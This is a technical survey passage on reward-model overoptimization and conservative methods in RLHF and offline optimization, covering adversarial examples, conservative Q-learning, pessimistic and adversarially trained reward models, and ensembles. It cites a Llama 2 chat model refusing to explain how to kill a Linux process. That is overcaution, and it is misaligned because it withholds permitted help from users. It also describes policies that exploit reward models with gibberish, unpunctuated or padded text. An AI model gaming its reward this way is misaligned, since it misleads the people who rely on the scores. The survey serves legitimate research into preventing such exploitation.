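Lambert and Calandra think the link between policy training and the evaluations contributes least to the problem, but it is where developers can most easily see it, by plotting the training reward against other measures of quality. Their examples include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggest that reward models overvalue cautious phrases and that training exploits this. But their position paper reports no experiments, and raters who actually preferred excessive caution could have caused the same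 refusals. Objective mismatch is a useful name for all these gaps, though it groups together bad labels, poor extrapolation and unrepresentative tests, which need different remedies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In Kurutach and colleagues' experiments, the reward function was known but the next state was uncertain. In RLHF, the next state is known because it is the existing text plus the word the language model adds. The policy can therefore produce every response it is rewarded for, but the reward model's score for that response may be wrong.

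Errors in the score also don't feed into further predictions. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, its estimated value is too high by 0.5, regardless of its length. Lambert and Calandra describe the usual form of RLHF as a *contextual bandit*, where the policy takes one action (the whole response) and receives one reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that when future steps carry no weight, a policy's value doesn't depend on the transition model, but a faulty reward function can still reverse the ranking of two policies. It also proves that any case of model exploitation has an equivalent with the true dynamics and a faulty reward function, but that the converse doesn't always hold.

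Shortening the simulated trajectory is a common defence against compounding error in learned dynamics models, but it has no direct counterpart when a reward model scores whole responses. With both kinds of model, however, the policy drifts towards inputs that the model overrates, and held-out tests fail to reveal this drift.

Errors can also compound in language models, because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. Lambert and Calandra compare this with one-step dynamics models, but these errors are in the text itself, which the reward model scores once it is finished. A closer parallel to exploiting a learned dynamics model would be a chatbot trained in long conversations with a learned simulation of a user. Each simulated reply would be a prediction that affects the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot could earn reward by steering towards replies that no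 real person would give.

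## Adversarial inputs and models trained to score them low

Since 2013, researchers in image recognition have searched for inputs that make a neural network give wrong answers, then retrained the network on them. Designers who work from fixed datasets later adapted this idea by searching for inputs that their model probably overrates and training the model to score them lower.

### Adversarial examples and fooling images

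Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. They started with an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$. They then looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier $C$ give that label, while keeping every pixel in its normal range:

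$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

In one demonstration, barely visible changes to several correctly classified images made a neural network label all of them as ostriches. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda that gets a different label after changes a person can't see.

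Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why an optimizer does so much better than chance. Consider a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. For an image with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the score rises by 19.6. If the sign of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.7. Neural networks are not linear,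 but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* takes one step that increases the classifier's loss $J$:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$, this made one digit classifier wrong on 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues used the term *fooling images* for images that people find unrecognizable but a network confidently assigns to a familiar category. A program can make one by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the network's score for a category such as "ostrich".

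This is the same computation as gradient ascent on a design. The same steps design a protein or a robot if the ostrich score is replaced with the protein's predicted brightness or the robot's predicted speed. Design searches usually produce something closer to a fooling image than to an adversarial example, because nothing keeps the result near its starting point. When Kumar and Levine optimized digits for thick strokes and got pixels scattered outside the digit, they had in effect made fooling images. RLHF training also searches for outputs that a learned model scores highly.

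### When the true score changes too

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on altered images alongside the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally and generated new altered images as the network changed. This reduced the error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

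Adversarial training needs a correct label for every altered image. This is easy in classification, because a change too small to see doesn't turn a panda into something else, so the altered image can keep its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the method to active learning, in which a model selects new inputs to be labeled, except that a "heuristic labeler" copies the labels from nearby points.

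Copying a design's value to similar designs doesn't work, because a small change can ruin a protein or a robot, or it can be the improvement the designer is looking for. In the earlier $4x - x^2$ example, the true value at $x = 1$ is 3. Copying that value to $x = 2$ would give too low a score, since the true value there is 4. At $x = 4$ the copied score would be far too high, since the true value is 0.

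Training the model to be smooth, so that its predictions change little between neighbouring inputs, is a weaker form of copying. Trabucco and colleagues point out that this may not help when the true function changes abruptly. For example, a smooth model would overrate a protein that doesn't fluoresce if all its neighbours do.

Kim and colleagues describe offline optimization as active learning with zero rounds, so the designer can't request labels for new designs but can still choose whether the model's scores err high or low. If the model underrates a good design, the designer misses an improvement, whereas the optimizer may select a bad design that the model overrates. Conservative methods therefore lower the scores of designs the optimizer would select unless the data support them.

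### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Levine and two colleagues first developed this kind of penalty for offline reinforcement learning. Many offline methods learn a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Training moves each estimate towards the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. The policy favours actions with high Q-values, including actions absent from the data. Overestimating one action therefore raises the estimate for the action before it, and offline training collects no new data that could correct the error.

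Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy prefers, and the second raises those of actions in the data. If a task ends after one action and each action has its own freely adjustable value, the solution is

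$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the policy always takes an action that appears in 10% of the data, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The penalty lowers that action's value by 0.9 and raises the value of the other, more common action by 0.1. An individual Q-value can therefore be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's average value in each recorded state is still no higher than its true value. Without the second term, they get a lower bound on every action's value, but the bound is more pessimistic than necessary.

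The method helped most when the data came from a mixture of policies. On records of a hopping robot that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On data from a single policy, it was usually about as good as earlier methods. Too much pessimism remains a concern. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it by computing each target from longer stretches of recorded behaviour, and reports better results than methods that look only one step ahead.

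### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues carried the penalty over to design. A *conservative objective model* is an ordinary surrogate model $\hat f$ trained with the loss

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\hat f(x)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\hat f(x)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of adversarial inputs. To produce one, the program starts from a design in the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current $\hat f$. It then updates $\hat f$ to lower the predictions for these inputs, raise the predictions for designs in the dataset, and fit the measured scores. As $\hat f$ changes, the same procedure finds new inputs to penalize.

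After training, the designer starts from the best recorded design and runs gradient ascent for 50 steps, the same number as in training. This keeps the search roughly within the region where training has lowered the predictions. The method needs only one network and no separate model of which designs are valid.

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose without new measurements. If it is too small, the model still overrates bad designs, and if it is too large, the optimizer has no reason to leave the data. A suitable value also depends on the scale of the scores. Trabucco and colleagues therefore standardized the scores and replaced the fixed weight with a constraint:

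$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\hat f(x)] \le \tau.$$

On average, the model may score the adversarial inputs at most $\tau$ standard deviations above the data. During training, the program raises $\alpha$ when the gap exceeds this limit and lowers it when the gap is smaller. Trabucco and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$ for all tasks with continuous designs and $\tau = 2.0$ for all those with discrete designs, such as DNA sequences. In tests on two tasks, larger values of $\tau$ made the search more stable, which is odd because a larger $\tau$ permits more optimistic predictions.

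### A straight line with a penalty

The $4x - x^2$ example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the model is again a straight line with slope $b$, and every adversarial input lies exactly 1 to the right of a data point. The average prediction for the adversarial inputs then exceeds the average for the data by $b$, so the penalty is $\alpha b$. Since the ordinary least-squares slope is 3 and the variance of points spread evenly between 0 and 1 is $1/12$, the part of the loss that depends on the slope is

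$$\alpha b + \tfrac{1}{24}(b-3)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $b = 3 - 12\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the slope falls to 1.2 and the line becomes about $1.07 + 1.2x$:

| $x$ | True value | Ordinary line | Conservative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.17 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.17 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.17 | 4.67 |
| 5 | −5 | 15.17 | 7.07 |

The conservative line underestimates the true value at $x = 2$, but it still overestimates the true value beyond about $x = 2.35$, by about 12 at $x = 5$. The adversarial inputs lie only between 1 and 2. Because the line slopes upwards, an optimizer that ran long enough would reach bad designs, so the method has to limit the number of steps.

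The penalty does help a search of limited length. With a total step size of 1, gradient ascent moves by the slope of the line. The ordinary line takes it from $x = 1$ to $x = 4$, where the true value is 0, while the conservative line takes it only to $x = 2.2$, where the true value is 3.96. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the conservative line is flat, so the search doesn't move.

This protection reduces accuracy. The ordinary line explains 99% of the variation in the data, but the conservative line explains only 64%. A neural network can fit a curve, so it can lower its predictions outside the data while losing less accuracy on the data itself.

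### What the lower bound guarantees

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the model does not overestimate the adversarial inputs on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)].$$

The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are limits on how fast the true function and the model can change between nearby inputs, and the model's limit is sufficiently larger. Otherwise, the model might be unable to fall steeply enough outside the data.
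- The network behaves like a very wide one trained in small steps, so that its output changes almost linearly with its parameters. Theorists call this the *neural tangent kernel* regime.
- The search for adversarial inputs includes some random noise, so that every input has a chance of appearing. The practical method uses no noise.

The inequality applies only to an average, although the researchers describe their models as never overestimating unfamiliar inputs near the data. In the straight-line example, the inequality holds once $\alpha$ reaches $1/12$. At that value, the line has a slope of 2, and its average prediction between 1 and 2 equals the true average of 3.67. Yet it predicts 4.67 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4.

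The average also covers searches that start from every part of the dataset, while the final search starts from the best recorded design. For the design this final search produces, the argument adds an error term that grows with the design's distance from the adversarial inputs used in training.

$\tau$ is also hard to choose. Adding a constant to every prediction leaves the penalty unchanged, so a fully trained model still gets the average score of the recorded designs right. If the constraint is at its limit, the average prediction for the adversarial inputs is that average plus $\tau$. This is a lower bound on their true average score only if the 50 steps of ascent improve the designs by at least $\tau$ on average. In the example the true improvement is 2, so any $\tau$ up to 2 works, but a designer with no measurements beyond $x = 1$ couldn't know that. The fixed values of 0.5 and 2.0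 are therefore practical choices, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that they are conservative on a new problem.

### Results on design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on the same seven tasks as plain gradient ascent. The average true score of the best of 128 proposals was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain ascent and 0.852 for ascent on the mean prediction of an ensemble.

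Much of the conservative model's lead came from one task, Hopper Controller, where it scored about 1.3 times as high as the ensemble mean, which scored 1.586. Without that task, the conservative model was still ahead, with an average of about 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the ensemble mean and 0.70 for plain ascent. It was also the only method whose best proposal beat the best recorded design on every task.

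Conservatism improved the median proposal on only some tasks. On Ant Morphology, where plain ascent had made good robots worse, the median score rose from 0.134 to 0.519. On D'Kitty it rose from 0.509 to 0.885. But it fell from 0.476 to 0.386 on Superconductor and from 0.609 to 0.497 on TF Bind 8, two tasks where plain ascent had worked well. The penalty apparently prevented extrapolation that would have succeeded. Even on Ant, the median proposal was slightly worse than the best design in the data, which scored 0.565.

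With the conservative model, the true score also depended less on when the search stopped. It stayed high as the search continued, without the early decline seen with plain ascent.

### A predicted score that doubles as a measure of familiarity

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, offer another way to understand the penalty. An *energy-based model* assigns each input an energy $E(x)$ and gives low-energy inputs a high probability:

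$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A common way to train one is *contrastive divergence*. The program starts from real examples, moves them a few steps towards inputs that the model considers probable, and then adjusts the model to favour the originals over the altered copies.

If the predicted score is the negative energy, $\hat f(x) = -E(x)$, the conservative penalty works almost exactly like contrastive divergence. The main difference is that contrastive divergence normally adds random noise at each step. Without noise, gradient ascent goes to the nearest peak, so its results tend to be less varied.

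Under this reading, the network's output predicts how good a design is, and the exponential of that output measures how much the design resembles the data. A design that scores 2 points higher than another is therefore about 7.4 times as probable under the model. With $\alpha = 0$, the network learns only to predict scores, and with a very large $\alpha$ it learns mostly what the data look like. The two aims conflict when the best valid designs are rare in the data.

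Beckham and Pal demonstrated this with points on a two-dimensional spiral, where points near the centre had the highest scores but only points on the spiral were valid. With $\alpha = 0$, the model's gradients pointed to the centre, which was invalid. With $\alpha = 50$, they pointed to the spiral but not specifically to its best part. None of the values in between produced points that were both valid and close to the centre.

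They trained two networks, one for the probability $p(x)$ and one for the score, and sampled designs in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{w\hat f(x)}$. A moderate weight $w$ produced points that were mostly on the spiral and near its centre. The sampling distribution has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty in RLHF, with $p(x)$ in place of the reference policy and $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. Plots of a two-dimensional toy problem are weak evidence that separate networks would work better on proteins or robots, but the derivation doesn't depend on them, and it explains why a penalty on scores can act like a restriction to familiar designs.

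### Adversarial training of reward models

Reward models have the same missing-label problem as surrogate models. When a policy finds an unusual response with a high score, there is no label to show whether the response is good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a second reward model to judge such responses without human raters.

They trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores low. Its training reward was

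$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T, \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. The weight $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, which favours responses that $R_2$ scores low over ones that both models score high, but by different amounts.

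The attack worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The smallest gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model could give high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined, from the smallest model to the largest. Ordinary training, even when continued well past its best point, succeeded as an attack in only 18% to 24% of cases. It therefore doesn't necessarily reach a reward model's worst errors, at least in a run of that length.

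To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The team tested 8-billion-parameter reward models trained this way, both with a gold reward model and with real preference data. On the real data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. With the gold model, the highest score improved only a little, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline, which helps developers who can't tell exactly when to stop. The process took 672 GPU hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary RLHF.

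The method depends on the second model being right when it disagrees with the first. The search does not target responses that both models overrate. If the second model wrongly gives a good response a low score, training teaches the new reward model to score it low too. Human judges did not confirm the assumed label in about a fifth of cases for the two largest models, so some labels are probably wrong. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs also made the final policy worse, and the researchers think this was because the adversarial responses were too similar.

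The disagreement between the two models was informative only for unusual responses. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 for adversarial responses and −0.05 for ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues therefore used disagreement to find training examples rather than to penalize every response.

### Pessimistic reward models

A closer equivalent of conservative objective models comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. They then continue training it to minimize

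$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{best}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] + c\,\mathcal L(r).$$

Here $y_{\text{best}}$ is the response that the current reward model ranks highest among 64 samples, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the reference policy, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. Best-of-n sampling replaces the 50 steps of gradient ascent. Training lowers the score of $y_{\text{best}}$ relative to $y_{\text{ref}}$, unless that would make the model fit the comparisons too badly. The weight $c$ sets the balance between lowering the score and fitting the comparisons. Unlike Bukharin and colleagues' method, this one doesn't use a second model to check whether $y_{\text{best}}$ is really bad.

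Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models for both policies and rewards. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the results with human-written summaries. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on both kinds of reward model, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Wins with a KL penalty | KL divergence | Wins without a KL penalty | KL divergence |
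|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. This best policy also moved very far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence doesn't always mean that quality has fallen. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model and can rule out good policies.

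The gain over standard practice was small, however. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won only 0.6 percentage points less often. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the judge preferred the new policy's summaries between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The results were stronger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the average probability of a positive review was 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO, the best alternative. Neither test used human judges, and in the second, the model that measured success had also supplied the training labels.

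Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on *coverage*, which is how well the comparisons reveal errors in a policy's estimated reward. If the dataset covers a good best-of-n policy, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward model will do nearly as well as that policy, and the bound on the shortfall halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward. The bound is very loose because it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between $-R$ and $R$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$.

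The guarantee covers best-of-n sampling but not the reinforcement learning results in the table. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, while the best policy in the table was 114 nats from the reference. In this experiment, pessimism learned from nearby responses evidently carried over to much more distant ones, but the training objective doesn't ensure that it will, as with the straight line at $x = 5$.

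## Ensembles and confidence bounds as lower estimates of reward

Conservative training changes the learned model to give low scores to unfamiliar inputs. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and estimates how wrong each prediction could be. The optimizer then maximizes the prediction minus the possible error, a value that the true reward probably exceeds.

Suppose the best available option is worth 5 and its lower estimate is 4. The optimizer picks the option with the highest lower estimate, so its pick has a lower estimate of at least 4. If no lower estimate exceeds its option's true value, the pick is worth at least 4, which is at most 1 less than the best option.

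*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives the same argument for policies. Let $J_{\text{low}}(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ be a lower estimate of each policy's true value, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest lower estimate. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*).$$

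The right-hand side involves only the best policy, so it doesn't matter how far the method underrates bad policies, as long as it never overrates them. A lower estimate of −100 for every policy would be correct but useless, because it would underrate the good policies too. The difficulty is to find estimates that are never too high for any policy and still close to the truth for good ones.

### A price on uncertain predictions

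Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied this principle to policies trained inside a learned dynamics model. They start from an exact formula for the simulator's error. Let $V(s)$ be the true value of continuing from state $s$ with policy $\pi$. The learned dynamics $\hat T$ and the true dynamics $T$ lead to different next states, which changes the expected value by

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')].$$

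Imagine running the policy in the simulator for some number of steps and then switching to the real world. An immediate switch gives the true return $J(\pi)$, and never switching gives the simulated return $\hat J(\pi)$. Each step of delay adds one discounted error $G$, so adding up all the delays gives

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

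The average is over simulated trajectories, which are cheap to produce. $G$ itself remains unknown, because it depends on the true value function, but it has a limit. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then $V$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two predictions, meaning the largest difference they could make to the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. The policy can then train on the penalized reward

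$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Its simulated return under this reward, $\tilde J(\pi)$, is never higher than its true return $J(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\tilde J$ and $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the total discounted value of $u$ along the simulated trajectories of any other policy $\pi$, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi).$$

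The factor of 2 arises because the simulator's estimate for $\pi$ may already be too low by $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, including the one that produced the data.

The penalty in the theory is severe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so a distance of just 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest reward possible in one step. Yu and colleagues had no way to compute a valid $u$, so they trained an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. They used the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$ and tuned $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate isn't guaranteed to be valid, since a network can predict a small standard deviation even when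 its mean is wrong.

The results on twelve standard datasets were mixed. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the penalized method did best on all three datasets that recorded a policy's whole training history. On the one for a hopping robot, for example, it scored 67.5, compared with 49.8 for the same method without the penalty. On another dataset for the same robot, which included expert behaviour, it scored only 23.7, while the unpenalized method scored 56.0 and imitating the data scored 111.9. The bound suggests that a policy shouldn't fall so far behind the recorded behaviour, so the practical error estimate was evidently a poor substitute for a valid one on that dataset.

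The penalty still let policies depart from the data in useful ways. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while the penalized method scored 4,017 and the unpenalized one 2,971. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, the penalized method scored 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded run, and the unpenalized one scored 14.

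### A halt state for unfamiliar situations

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a graded penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the learned model is accurate, and unknown ones. A policy that tries an unknown pair in the simulator moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step brings a large negative reward.

To tell known combinations of state and action from unknown ones, they trained four dynamics models with different initial weights and data orders. A combination counts as unknown if any two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a chosen threshold.

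Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this modified simulator can exceed its true value only by error terms that shrink as the dataset grows. With unlimited data from a fixed source and perfect planning, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first meets an unknown combination. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 181 if that happens at step 10 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. Since no two policies can differ by more than 200, the first figure is hardly a guarantee.

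In experiments without the halt state, policies trained in the learned simulator at first did as well as some existing offline methods, but for several robots their real performance deteriorated after a few hundred updates. With the halt state, real performance rose almost steadily, and the simulated value never went far above real performance.

Yu and colleagues argue that a reward penalty has an advantage over a halt state because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to states the data covers. Benchmark results don't settle whether the penalty works better. The halt-state method averaged 64.4 over the twelve datasets, compared with 36.6 for the penalty method and 54.9 for conservative Q-learning. It beat the penalty method on all eight datasets for hopping and walking robots. On the four cheetah datasets, it lost three by about 9 to 13 points and nearly tied on the fourth.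 The two methods also differ in how they detect errors and train policies, so the choice between a penalty and a halt state may not explain the gap.

Later work uses both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for policies that run on real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated trajectories in a halt state with zero reward.

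### Combining several reward models

In RLHF the uncertain quantity is the score of a finished response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained $k$ reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$ and compared three ways of combining their scores for a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

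*Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and *uncertainty-weighted optimization* applies a penalty for variance among the scores. The mean alone is not conservative, because one very high score can raise it.

Suppose five reward models score three responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
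| B | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.65 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Ranking by the mean selects B over A, while ranking by the minimum or with the variance penalty selects A. The conservative rules avoid a mistake if B's true reward is 0.5, but lose half a point of reward if it is 2.5.

The variance penalty selects B only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.29. A suitable $\lambda$ depends on the units of the scores, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, rather than the variance, avoids this dependence on units.

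Now suppose C is a bad response that all five models overrate, such as a long, confident answer that is wrong. All three rules choose it. The minimum protects against overoptimization only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and the variance penalty is zero when the models agree.

How often all five models overrate the same response depends on how their errors are related. If each model were equally likely to score a response too high or too low, independently of the others, all five would overrate one response in 32. If they all made the same errors, they would all overrate the same half of the responses, so the four extra models would add nothing.

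### An experiment with five reward models

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in an open version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy had written to 46,000 prompts. Since human raters often disagree, the team made a second dataset in which they switched 25% of the labels.

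Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determined the data order and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score, but all five started from the same pretrained language model. The main results come from proxies with 44 million parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either kind of label.

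Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. Eliminating it with a single reward model and noisy labels took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

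The ensembles also helped with larger reward models and different amounts of data, so their benefit adds to that of scale. Fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, although all five must then score every response.

These results are good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that vary with the random seed, but weaker evidence about real preference data. Switched labels follow no pattern, whereas human raters can share a bias, as Ziegler and colleagues' raters did. Every member of an ensemble would tend to learn that bias.

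### The errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year, using human preference data. For each model size, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get the 25 reward models mentioned earlier. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

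Separate pretraining made the ensemble members more diverse. Given 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to select among several summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the unoptimized policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rate rose to 87.3% for ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

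The rule for combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble members. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. In Coste and colleagues' results, by contrast, the conservative rules had a clear advantage when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models. It also occurred in many cases with shared-pretraining ensembles, but it occurred with separate-pretraining ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size. Scoring with a second judge, a language model not trained on the preference data, revealed more overoptimization than scoring with the larger reward model. Apparently, a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can share some of their errors.

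Eisenstein and colleagues then found faults that even the most diverse ensembles missed because every member rewarded them. One was the jump in list-formatted answers. Summaries also doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared, in order, with the source. Raters had only slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, but training amplified both preferences. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

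One explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy to a region where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong way.

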